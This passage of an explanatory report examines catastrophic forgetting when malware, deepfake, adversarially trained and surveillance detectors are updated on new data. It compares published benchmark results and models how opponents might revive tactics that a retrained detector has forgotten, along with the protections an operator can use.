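| Before any update | 0.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Joint training | 0.1 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 11.9 | 10.4 | 41.4 | 20.6 |
| EWC | 8.6 | 10.9 | 45.7 | 17.3 |
| DER++ | 2.9 | 21.5 | 28.8 | 9.6 |
| GradMatch | 3.3 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 6.4 |
| SOYO | 1.2 | 13.7 | 54.7 | 9.4 |
| S-Prompts | 1.9 | 16.6 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| PINA | 1.7 | 11.0 | 53.1 | 10.3 |

SOYO had the highest average accuracy of the six methods and also the largest skin-tone gap, nearly 55 points. All six methods had a larger age gap than naive fine-tuning. An operator who chose a method by average accuracy alone could therefore end up with a detector that works badly for some people. (SOYO, S-Prompts and PINA didn't start from the detector in the first row, so their changes from it are only a rough guide.)

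The measures rank the methods differently, though. SOYO's accuracy gap for skin tone was larger than that of naive fine-tuning, but the share of fakes it caught varied less than half as much between skin tones. The accuracy gap can mislead because it depends on the mix of real and fake images in each group. If 60 per cent of one group's test images were real and only 10 per cent of another's, a detector that called every image real would show a gap of 50 points, although it treated every image the same way. The gap also depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy, so it is less stable if either has few images.

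Even so, every method in the table except joint training widened the differences between skin tones on both measures. A detector that misses fakes of some people more often protects them less against impersonation, and if it flags their real photographs as fake more often, an identity check may wrongly reject them.

Forgetting could affect groups unequally even when overall accuracy fell only modestly. With DER++, accuracy on the third generator fell by only about 6 per cent after the detector had learned it, but the accuracy gap between age groups grew more on that generator than on any other.

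### Does too little data explain the gap?

A possible explanation is that continual learning preserves performance on whatever is common in the training data, so performance drops most for groups with few images. Das and colleagues tested this with one method of each type.

GradMatch stored images from each group in close proportion to the group's share of the training data, so rare groups got little rehearsal. This supports the simple explanation, at least for replay.

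SOYO picked the right generator's prompt for fewer than half of the test images of people with the darkest skin tones and for 50 to 60 per cent of those with the lightest, even though the training data contained more images of people with the darkest tones. It picked the right prompt as often for images of children as for images of adults, even though images of children were about as scarce as images of elderly people.

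Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects the weights that matter for the data as a whole, so a group whose important weights differ gets less protection. The researchers compared the protected weights with those that mattered for each group. Dark-skinned women made up about 12 per cent of the training data but were better protected than medium-skinned women, who made up about 34 per cent.

Collecting more images of under-represented people might therefore reduce the gap for a replay method without fixing it for the other two. Das and colleagues suggest that safeguards should depend on the method and should work without demographic labels in training, because demographic data are sensitive. Testing for unequal losses still requires such labels for at least some archived images.

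### Old fakes and future fakes

A deepfake detector that can still detect fakes from every known generator may fail on the next one. In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) measured detection of fakes from both past and future generators, using six datasets released between 2018 and 2024. They simulated 80 monthly updates of four small image classifiers, each fast enough to run on a phone.

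The simulation keeps old fakes in use as new ones arrive. At each update, a program picks from the datasets released so far, and each dataset is half as likely to be picked as the next newer one. Once all six are available, the newest has a 51 per cent chance and the oldest has a 1.6 per cent chance. Even naive fine-tuning therefore includes a little old data.

The table shows the final AUC on all six datasets when each month brought 800 images.

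| Classifier | Naive fine-tuning | Best continual-learning method | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.777 | 0.932 | 0.960 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.593 | 0.852 | 0.871 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.636 | 0.827 | 0.861 |
| FastViT | 0.502 | 0.705 | 0.726 |

In each case the best method was CLS-ER, alone or with EWC, which closed between 85 and 93 per cent of the gap. CLS-ER combines replay with slowly changing copies of the model. The replay stores were small, holding at most 1,600 images.

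The updates were also much faster than full retraining. One full retraining of MobileNetV4 took about 52 hours on a single graphics processor, while all 80 updates with CLS-ER and EWC took about 18 minutes. However, full retraining ran for 100,000 steps with 96 images each, while the updates ran for 4,000 steps with 16. Fontana and colleagues didn't test whether a much shorter full retraining would have done nearly as well.

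They say that every continual-learning method beat naive fine-tuning, but their figures include exceptions. With only 160 images a month, for example, ViT-Tiny scored 0.662 with naive fine-tuning and 0.556 with ESMER, a replay method.

No method did well on fakes from generators that hadn't yet appeared in training. The average AUC on future datasets was between about 0.47 and 0.57 for every classifier and method, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In more than 600 simulations, the best AUC on the next dataset was 0.594. Methods that stayed better at detecting old fakes were no better at detecting future ones.

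Fontana and colleagues propose that each generator leaves its own signature, so no detector can learn to recognize deepfakes in general from past examples. Their data don't support a claim this broad, because the datasets differ in more than the generator. Some contain videos of faces and others still images. The last two, COCOFake and CIFAKE, both include images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet no detector trained on data up to COCOFake had an AUC above 0.594 on CIFAKE. A new generator can't fully explain that failure. The detectors may have relied on the subjects, sizes or processing of the images.

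Wang, Lan and colleagues are more optimistic in *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026). They argue that all generated images share some features, and that a detector built on a large pretrained vision model can learn them. Their initial detector beat the best earlier one by 5.5 points of average precision on a benchmark of 27 generators. They then updated it for generators in order of their release, up to August 2024, and report an average accuracy of 92.2 per cent.

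Part of their method averages the weights from before and after an update:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Their analysis suggests setting λ to 1/T at the Tth task. In the two-weight alarm, the second task would then end halfway between (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.2), where both answers are correct. If the same correction came as the tenth task, the weights would move only a tenth of the way, and the benign program B would still set off the alarm with a score of 0.675. Averaging can therefore undo some of the damage from an update, but this rule also makes each later update less able to correct mistakes.

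### Gradual and abrupt drift

The two fields probably differ mainly because their data drifted in different ways. Malware changed gradually in EMBER. About 60 per cent of January's families were still present in February, and the Emotet family was among the ten most common in 11 of the 12 months. Training on each month's new data therefore reinforced many old skills without deliberate replay, and naive fine-tuning never averaged below 91.3 per cent.

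In Das and colleagues' sequence, each generator appeared only once, and the change from altered videos to fully generated faces was abrupt. Their detector was pretrained, which usually reduces forgetting, but it still forgot far more than the malware detectors, which started from random weights.

In Fontana and colleagues' simulation, old fakes slowly become rarer in the stream rather than vanishing. This is probably more realistic, because people continue to use old image generators after new ones come out. Even so, naive fine-tuning finished 0.18 to 0.28 of AUC behind full retraining, so the small natural supply of old fakes didn't replace planned replay.

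The experiments also differed in what each update contained. A malware update covered a month or a year of mixed files, while each of Das and colleagues' updates covered a single generator. A malware detector would probably forget more if it were trained on one family at a time, and a deepfake detector would probably forget less if each update mixed several generators. Operators can partly control this by waiting until they have examples from several new generators and training on them together with older fakes. This avoids a long round of training on one kind of image, but the detector takes longer to learn to detect fakes from the first of those generators.

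### What the test sequences leave out

All these experiments gave the detector correct labels as soon as each update began. Rahman and colleagues note that antivirus companies often need weeks to agree on a new variant. With a four-week delay, a detector updated on 1 July would learn only from files that arrived by early June. The experiments also left out the 200,000 EMBER files without a clear label, a fifth of the total. Those files are probably harder than average to classify.

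Before updating a deepfake detector, the operator has to find out that a new generator exists and obtain examples of its output. Wang and colleagues point out that only a few may be available, especially if the developer hasn't released the model. But in Das and colleagues' sequence, the training set for each generator had between about 4,800 and 424,000 fakes. The sequence's dates are also approximate, because they are the dates when collections of images became public, which may be well after people began using the generators. The study appeared in October 2026, but its newest fakes are from 2023.

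The tests also used an unrealistic proportion of harmful files. About half of the EMBER files were malicious, while most files on an ordinary computer are benign. Rahman and colleagues' jointly trained detector had an error rate of 4.1 per cent. At that rate, a million files, which is less than a day's intake at VirusTotal, would produce 41,000 mistakes. A seemingly minor loss of one or two points could therefore overwhelm the people who investigate alarms.

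Researchers can also choose settings after seeing the results, while an operator has to choose them before the next year's deepfakes exist. Fontana and colleagues ran 618 combinations of methods and settings, and adjusted the learning rate, store size and penalty strength to the amount of data per month. The best published result is therefore closer to what a method can achieve with lucky tuning than to what an operator should expect.

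The order of the data in these tests was fixed in advance, but real attackers can find out what a deployed detector no longer catches and choose their next file or image accordingly.

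## Surveillance and opponents who return to old tactics

Malware authors, smugglers and fraudsters adapt to what gets caught, so an operator who retrains a detector on recent cases is using data that these opponents have partly chosen. If an update makes the detector forget an old tactic, opponents have a reason to return to it.

### The retrograde attack

In *MADAR*, Rahman and colleagues call this danger a retrograde malware attack. A company trains and releases a malware detector, then updates it on new samples only, and the detector gradually stops recognizing older malware. Attackers then send out the forgotten malware again, perhaps slightly modified, and the detector lets it through. Unless the company protects the detector's ability to recognize older malware, the attack becomes more likely to succeed with each update. Forgetting also affects users who are not attacked, because the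 detector starts to flag legitimate programs as malicious.

An old tactic may be missing from the new samples because the detector was good at catching it. While the two-weight alarm gives the malicious pattern A a score of 1, attackers gain nothing by sending A, so they stop. The next batch of files then contains the benign program B but no examples of A, and naive fine-tuning on B lowers A's score to 0.1.

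Some training procedures strengthen this effect. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that updates an image classifier with a few examples of each new attack. Before each update, the system discards the examples the model already classifies correctly, since an old attack that recurs needs no new adaptation. This saves effort, but the discarded examples would also have served as replay. The system protects old skills in other ways, by freezing the layers that extract features and storing a typical set of features for each class and attack. An operator who copied the filter without those safeguards would train only on the detector's failures. Investigators can introduce the same bias if they build training sets mainly from incidents the system missed.

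Tactics also disappear for reasons other than the defenses against them. For example, the monthly turnover of malware families in EMBER doesn't show whether antivirus programs drove out the missing ones.

### When an old tactic becomes worth reviving

Forgetting can change which tactic an opponent chooses, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each success is worth 20 to the opponent. A new tactic costs 10 to develop, and the detector catches it 20 per cent of the time, so its average gain is 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6. Reviving an old tactic costs only 1. If the detector catches the old tactic with probability d, its average gain is 20(1 − d) − 1. The opponent therefore gains more on average by reviving the old tactic once d falls below 65 per cent.

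Suppose also that the detector initially catches 95 per cent of attempts that use the old tactic, and that each update that leaves out this tactic reduces the detection rate to four fifths of its previous value.

| Updates without the old tactic | Share of attempts caught | Average gain from reviving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 |
| 1 | 76% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 61% | 6.8 |
| 3 | 49% | 9.3 |
| 4 | 39% | 11.2 |

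After two updates, the old tactic is a better choice than a new one. In general, revival pays when

$$d_{\text{old}} < d_{\text{new}} + \frac{c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}}{V}$$

where d is the detection rate for each tactic, c is its cost, and V is the value of a success.

The formula implies that better detection of new tactics makes old ones more attractive. If the detector caught half of attempts with a new tactic, developing one would gain nothing on average, and the threshold for revival would rise to 95 per cent. Any forgetting would then make the old tactic worthwhile. Punishment makes old tactics less attractive. If each detection also carries a penalty of 20 for the opponent, the threshold in the original example falls to 42.5 per cent, and revival isn't worthwhile until the fourth update.

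Slower forgetting only delays the point at which opponents benefit from reviving an old tactic. If each update keeps 90 per cent of the previous detection rate, revival becomes worthwhile after four updates. If each keeps 99 per cent, it becomes worthwhile after 38, which is just over three years of monthly updates. The operator has to hold detection above the threshold indefinitely to remove the incentive. Replay can do this, provided that the store still contains examples of the tactic.

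If a detector forgets a tactic after two updates without it, opponents with three old tactics might never need a new one. With monthly updates, they could use the first in January, the second in February and the third in March, then return to the first in April. However, the results of Evron and colleagues on repeated tasks suggest that the detector might forget less with each round, at least when one set of weights can catch all three tactics.

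### Training against past opponents

Programs that learn to play games can cycle through strategies in a similar way if they train only against their latest opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns to beat rock will play paper. Its opponent switches to scissors, the program switches to rock, and the opponent switches to paper. Each change beats the other player's last move, but neither player improves.

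In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a remedy called a hall of fame. It keeps strong players from earlier generations, and new players compete against a sample of them as well as against current opponents. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate version, training in a league that included frozen copies of earlier players and players trained to find weaknesses in the others.

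A detector can use an archive of old tactics as its hall of fame, and this may help it more than it would help a rock-paper-scissors player. No single move beats rock, paper and scissors, so the player can do no better than choose at random. But a single set of weights may catch every old tactic, just as (−1, 2) lets the alarm classify both A and B correctly. Where such weights exist, the cycle comes from forgetting rather than the game itself, so training against past opponents can end it.

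Adversarial training, a common way to make image classifiers resist attack, is also a contest of this kind. A program alters training images to fool the current version of the classifier, which then trains on the altered images. As the classifier changes, the program produces new alterations, and the old ones drop out of the training data. Wang and Ding (*Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, 2025) divided this process into five stages and saved altered images that the classifier labelled correctly at each stage. By the end of training, it misclassified an average of 10 per cent of the saved images from CIFAR-10 and 24 per cent of those from TinyImageNet, a harder collection.

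Age explains only part of this loss, because the error rate did not rise steadily from the newest images to the oldest. On CIFAR-10, the final classifier misclassified 12 per cent of the images saved in the first stage and 10 per cent of those saved in the last. On TinyImageNet, the harder dataset, it misclassified 41 per cent of the first stage's images but only 18 to 24 per cent of those from each later stage. During the contest, the classifier therefore lost much of what it had learned from the earliest attacks on TinyImageNet.

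### Continual robust training

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied a defender who learns about new kinds of attack one at a time. They first trained an image classifier to withstand a single kind, then fine-tuned it as each of three others appeared. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 and these attacks, in order:

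1. changes to the image with a limit on their total size (ℓ2)
2. small spatial distortions
3. changes with a limit at every pixel (ℓ∞)
4. shifts in colour.

Each version was tested with alterations that a program had designed to fool it. An old attack could therefore return in a form adapted to the updated model, which is a harder test than replaying old files.

Their remedy adds a penalty to every round of training:

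$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'}\lVert h(x') - h(x_i)\rVert$$

L_attack is the classification loss on altered images, h(x) is the classifier's list of raw scores for an image x, and x′ ranges over the altered versions of x the attack allows. The penalty discourages large changes in the scores when an attacker alters the image.

A theorem explains why this might protect against old attacks as well as new ones. Let L₁ and L₂ be the classifier's losses under two attacks, and let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the farthest that each attack can move the scores for image x. With high probability,

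$$L_1 - L_2 \le M\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_1(x_i) + d_2(x_i)\right) + D$$

where M limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D allows for measuring the distances on only n images. The main step is the triangle inequality. If one attack can move an image's scores by at most 0.2 and another by at most 0.3, the two attacked versions have scores at most 0.5 apart, so their losses can't differ much either. With 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, D is about 1.4 per cent of the largest possible loss.

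The theorem limits the difference between the two losses but not their size, so a classifier that gave every image the same scores would satisfy it perfectly and still be useless. In practice, the penalty lowered the initial model's accuracy on unaltered images only from 91.2 to 89.4 per cent.

The table shows accuracy after the last of the three updates. In the final column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

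| Attacks used in each update | Unaltered | ℓ2 | Spatial | ℓ∞ | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Newest only, with penalty | 90.5% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |
| Sample of known attacks | 86.6% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Sample of known attacks, with penalty | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |
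| Most damaging known attack on each image | 83.6% | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% |

When each update trained the classifier on only the newest attack, its accuracy against spatial distortions fell from 54.5 per cent just after it had trained on them to 11.2 per cent one update later and 3.9 per cent after another. That is close to the 2.1 per cent it scored before training on them, and the decline is much faster than in the invented example. An operator who tested only unaltered images and the newest attack would have seen scores of 90.4 and 69.0 per cent and no sign of this decline.

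Accuracy against the original ℓ2 attack fell from 69.7 to 45.5 per cent after training on spatial distortions, then rose to 70.5 per cent after training on ℓ∞ attacks, although the classifier had not trained on ℓ2 attacks again. This is probably because ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks both change pixel values directly, so learning to resist one helps with the other. A classifier is therefore most likely to forget how to resist an attack if none of the later ones resemble it.

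Sampling from all known attacks worked better than the penalty alone, and combining the two worked better still. The rule picks each attack in proportion to the classifier's recent error on it, so an attack with an error of 60 per cent is picked three times as often as one with 20 per cent. Training on the most damaging attack for each image gave slightly better protection against all four, but the last update took 8.5 hours instead of 3.4.

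Dai and colleagues also compared their method with training from scratch on all four attacks. The best from-scratch method withstood all four on 37.4 per cent of images but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for their whole sequence of updates. A faster from-scratch method, which picks attacks at random, took 13 hours and withstood all four on 30.8 per cent. On two other datasets, training from scratch did better than their updates. The penalty is therefore a useful addition to replay, but even the best model in the table failed on nearly two-thirds of the images when the attacker could choose among the four attacks.

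### Easy cases can erase hard ones

The order of attacks can matter too. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, trained classifiers on two attacks in succession. FGSM alters an image in a single step, while PGD takes many small steps and is harder to resist.

On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on FGSM attacks and then on PGD attacks was 34.9 per cent accurate against FGSM, compared with 49.8 per cent for one trained on both together. When the order was reversed, accuracy against PGD was 17.1 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for joint training. Similarly, further training on unaltered images reduced a PGD-trained classifier's accuracy against PGD to 15.2 per cent.

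This suggests that updating a surveillance system during a quiet period, when recent cases involve only ordinary activity and clumsy attempts at evasion, could weaken its detection of more skilful opponents. The evidence comes from small images under artificial attacks, so the effect might be much larger or smaller in a camera network.

Zhou and Hua reduced forgetting without storing earlier attacks. Their method adds noise to the new images, rotates or crops them, and blends pairs of them, then trains the updated model to match the old model's outputs on these altered images. It raised accuracy against PGD after training on FGSM to 43.0 per cent, slightly above joint training, while EWC reached 24.4 per cent. EWC did much better on handwritten digits, keeping 94.8 per cent accuracy where an unprotected classifier kept 2.6 per cent, so results on simple images can greatly overstate how well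 a remedy works.

### Recognizing people across cameras

Person re-identification matches images of the same person from different cameras, usually by general appearance. The system converts each image into a list of features and looks for stored images with similar features. New cameras bring different lighting, angles and crowds. *Vision-Language Attribute Disentanglement and Reinforcement for Lifelong Person Re-Identification* (2026) points out that models trained for a single setting are of limited use in real surveillance systems, where conditions keep changing. Researchers therefore train one model on a sequence of camera datasets and test it on all of them.

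Their main measure is mean average precision. For each search, the system ranks the stored images by similarity. If the two images of the right person rank first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 75 per cent. The final score is the mean over all searches.

*Bi-C2R* (2025) compares several methods on five datasets. The table shows its results for joint training, the distillation method LwF, and DKP, the sequential method with the highest average. The datasets are listed in training order.

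| Dataset | Joint training | LwF | DKP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 68.1% | 56.3% | 60.3% |
| CUHK-SYSU | 81.4% | 72.9% | 83.6% |
| DukeMTMC | 60.4% | 29.6% | 51.6% |
| MSMT17 | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.7% |
| CUHK03 | 42.7% | 36.1% | 43.6% |
| Average | 55.4% | 40.2% | 51.8% |

DKP closed about three-quarters of the gap between LwF and joint training. Like iCaRL, it stores prototypes, here for the people it has learned to recognize.

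Forgetting does not account for all of LwF's shortfall. LwF scored 6.6 points below joint training on CUHK03, which it learned last and so had no later training to make it forget. *Beyond Discrete Samples* (2025) reports results for the same five datasets in a different order, with DukeMTMC first and Market-1501 third instead of the reverse. In both cases, LwF scored higher on the dataset when it came first than when it came third: 42.7 per cent against 29.6 on DukeMTMC, and 56.3 against 34.4 on Market-1501. The two studies may differ in other ways, but if forgetting were the main problem, LwF should have done worst on the datasets it learned first. It seems to have preserved what it learned from its first dataset in a way that limited how well it learned the later ones.

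The size of the gap also depends on the method used for comparison. In *Beyond Discrete Samples*, joint training averaged 66.8 per cent and LwF averaged 37.2, a gap of almost 30 points instead of 15.

When people wear the same clothes in every image of a dataset, the model can learn to rely on clothing, which leads to mistakes on datasets where people change clothes. *SCORE* (2026) attributes worse forgetting to this conflict when training alternates between the two kinds of dataset. The paper also notes that privacy concerns are turning researchers away from methods that store old images. This rules out ordinary replay, which has been among the most reliable remedies in other fields.

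These experiments show that a system can get worse at an old site after training on a new one. They do not show how it would perform against people who deliberately returned to an old disguise, because nobody in the experiments was trying to evade the cameras.

### When stored features no longer match

Updating a re-identification model can cause another kind of loss, even if the new version is better at telling people apart. Suppose the old version converted a photograph of a suspect into the features (1, 0), and the operator saved these and deleted the photograph. If the new version converts another photograph of the suspect into (0, 1), the old and new features have a similarity of zero, so the search fails.

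An operator who still has the photographs can run them all through the new version, but privacy rules may have required the operator to delete them. In *Bi-C2R*, LwF's average was 40.2 per cent when it could process the old images again and 22.6 per cent when it could not. The share of searches in which the right person came first fell from 50.6 to 29.0 per cent. Part of this drop may have another cause, because LwF's score on the last dataset also fell, from 36.1 to 23.3 per cent, although the current version should have produced that dataset's features.

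*Bi-C2R* proposes training a small network to convert old features into the new form. The system then stores a weighted average of the converted features and the old ones:

$$F_{\text{new}} = \varepsilon F_{\text{old}} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\theta(F_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ is the conversion, and ε is larger the more the update has changed the model's similarity judgements. Converting stored features avoids the need to keep photographs, but after ten updates the oldest features have been converted ten times, so errors can build up. An agency with a watch list should therefore test old entries separately after each update, using their converted features, because a test that processes both photographs with the new version would miss these errors.

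### Face recognition and masks

The COVID-19 pandemic gave face recognition developers a sudden reason to adapt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on faces with digitally added masks. According to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre-pandemic lowered*, even the best had error rates between 5 and 50 per cent.

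Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, then tested 65 newer algorithms for NIST. They compared photographs from US border crossings with those from applications for immigration benefits, using a total of 6.2 million images. They measured how often an algorithm failed to match two photographs of the same person when its threshold allowed at most one false match in 100,000 comparisons between different people.

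On masked faces, the newer algorithms had a median failure rate about 25 per cent lower than the older ones, and some developers cut their rates by up to a factor of ten. In the best cases, the failure rate was 0.3 to 0.5 per cent without masks and 2.4 to 5 per cent with them.

This progress doesn't appear to have made the best systems worse at recognizing unmasked faces. Their failure rate without masks was still about 0.3 per cent, the same as before the pandemic. However, individual products could have got worse without changing that figure, because different algorithms may have the lowest failure rate at different times. To check for forgetting, NIST would have to compare each developer's old and new versions on the same unmasked photographs, preferably counting negative flips.

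The test is also weak evidence about naive fine-tuning, because NIST didn't train the algorithms or know whether developers had designed them for masks. Developers may well have trained on masked and unmasked faces together, since passports still showed whole faces. NIST also tested every new algorithm on both kinds of image, so a developer who neglected unmasked faces would have scored poorly on them.

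Ngan and colleagues suggest a design that would help preserve the older skill. The system checks both photographs for a mask, then compares whole faces if it finds none and only the area around the eyes otherwise. This resembles giving each update its own parameters, but choosing the right ones is easier because a mask is usually visible.

Adapting to masks could also create new errors. When both photographs showed masks, most algorithms falsely matched different people 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold. Many also missed fewer genuine matches, so an operator who counted only missed matches would have thought the algorithms had improved.

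### Evidence from state systems

None of these studies documents a state surveillance system losing the ability to detect something through retraining. Rahman and colleagues present the retrograde attack as a threat model, and the re-identification studies use research datasets. NIST used photographs from government operations, but it tested algorithms that developers had submitted, and the people in the photographs were mostly cooperative travellers facing a camera.

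This doesn't mean it has never happened. An agency might not notice that it had stopped detecting a tactic, and if it did, it would have good reason to keep the failure secret. For now, the risk to state surveillance is an inference from experiments. It applies most strongly to systems that operators update only on recent data. A system retrained on a full archive should be much safer, but an agency that buys a finished product may not know how the developer trains it.

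### Keeping old tactics detectable

The most direct protection is to keep an archive of old cases and test each new version on every old tactic separately before release. In the invented example, the operator would reject any version that caught less than 65 per cent of a tactic. It would also want a margin above that, because with 300 test cases a measured rate near 65 per cent has a standard error of just under three points. If the law requires an agency to delete old footage, its staff could act out known tactics to create new examples, though staged cases may be easier to detect than real ones.

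Exact lists, such as a list of stolen passport numbers, are also safe from retraining, but they have the same weakness as malware signatures.

Keeping an older detector running beside the new one preserves what the older one can detect but produces extra false alarms. Using detectors from different developers may also help, because their updates are less likely to remove the same capabilities at the same time. If several agencies rely on the same product, a single bad update could weaken detection at all of them at once.

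Experienced staff may remember tactics that the model has forgotten, but this helps only if they see the relevant cases. In many systems, people review only the cases that the model flags, so they don't see the ones it misses. If an agency also reviewed 200 randomly chosen unflagged cases a day, and a revived tactic accounted for one in 10,000 of them, its staff would see an example about once every 50 days and would still have to recognize it. Written records of old tactics help when experienced staff leave.

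### What opponents would need to know

To plan a return to an old tactic, opponents would need to know that an update had weakened its detection and that no other safeguard would catch it. Outsiders rarely have this information. The operator can make it harder for opponents to obtain by keeping training data and update schedules confidential and by not revealing which check caught them.

Opponents without inside knowledge have to guess whether the detector has forgotten an old tactic. In the invented example, trying the old tactic while the detector still catches 95 per cent of attempts gains nothing on average, compared with 6 for a new tactic, so a wrong guess loses 6. After two updates, reviving the old tactic gains only 0.84 more per attempt than developing a new one, so opponents would need eight attempts to make up for one wrong guess. After four updates, they would need only two. Uncertainty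 therefore protects the operator somewhat while forgetting is mild, but much less once it is severe.

Keeping retraining secret can't prevent people from reviving an old tactic by chance. Some will use it because it is cheap or because they don't know that it used to fail. If 100 independent groups each have a 1 per cent chance of trying it in a given month, the chance that at least one tries it is 63 per cent. If the tactic works, others may copy it without knowing that the detector was retrained.
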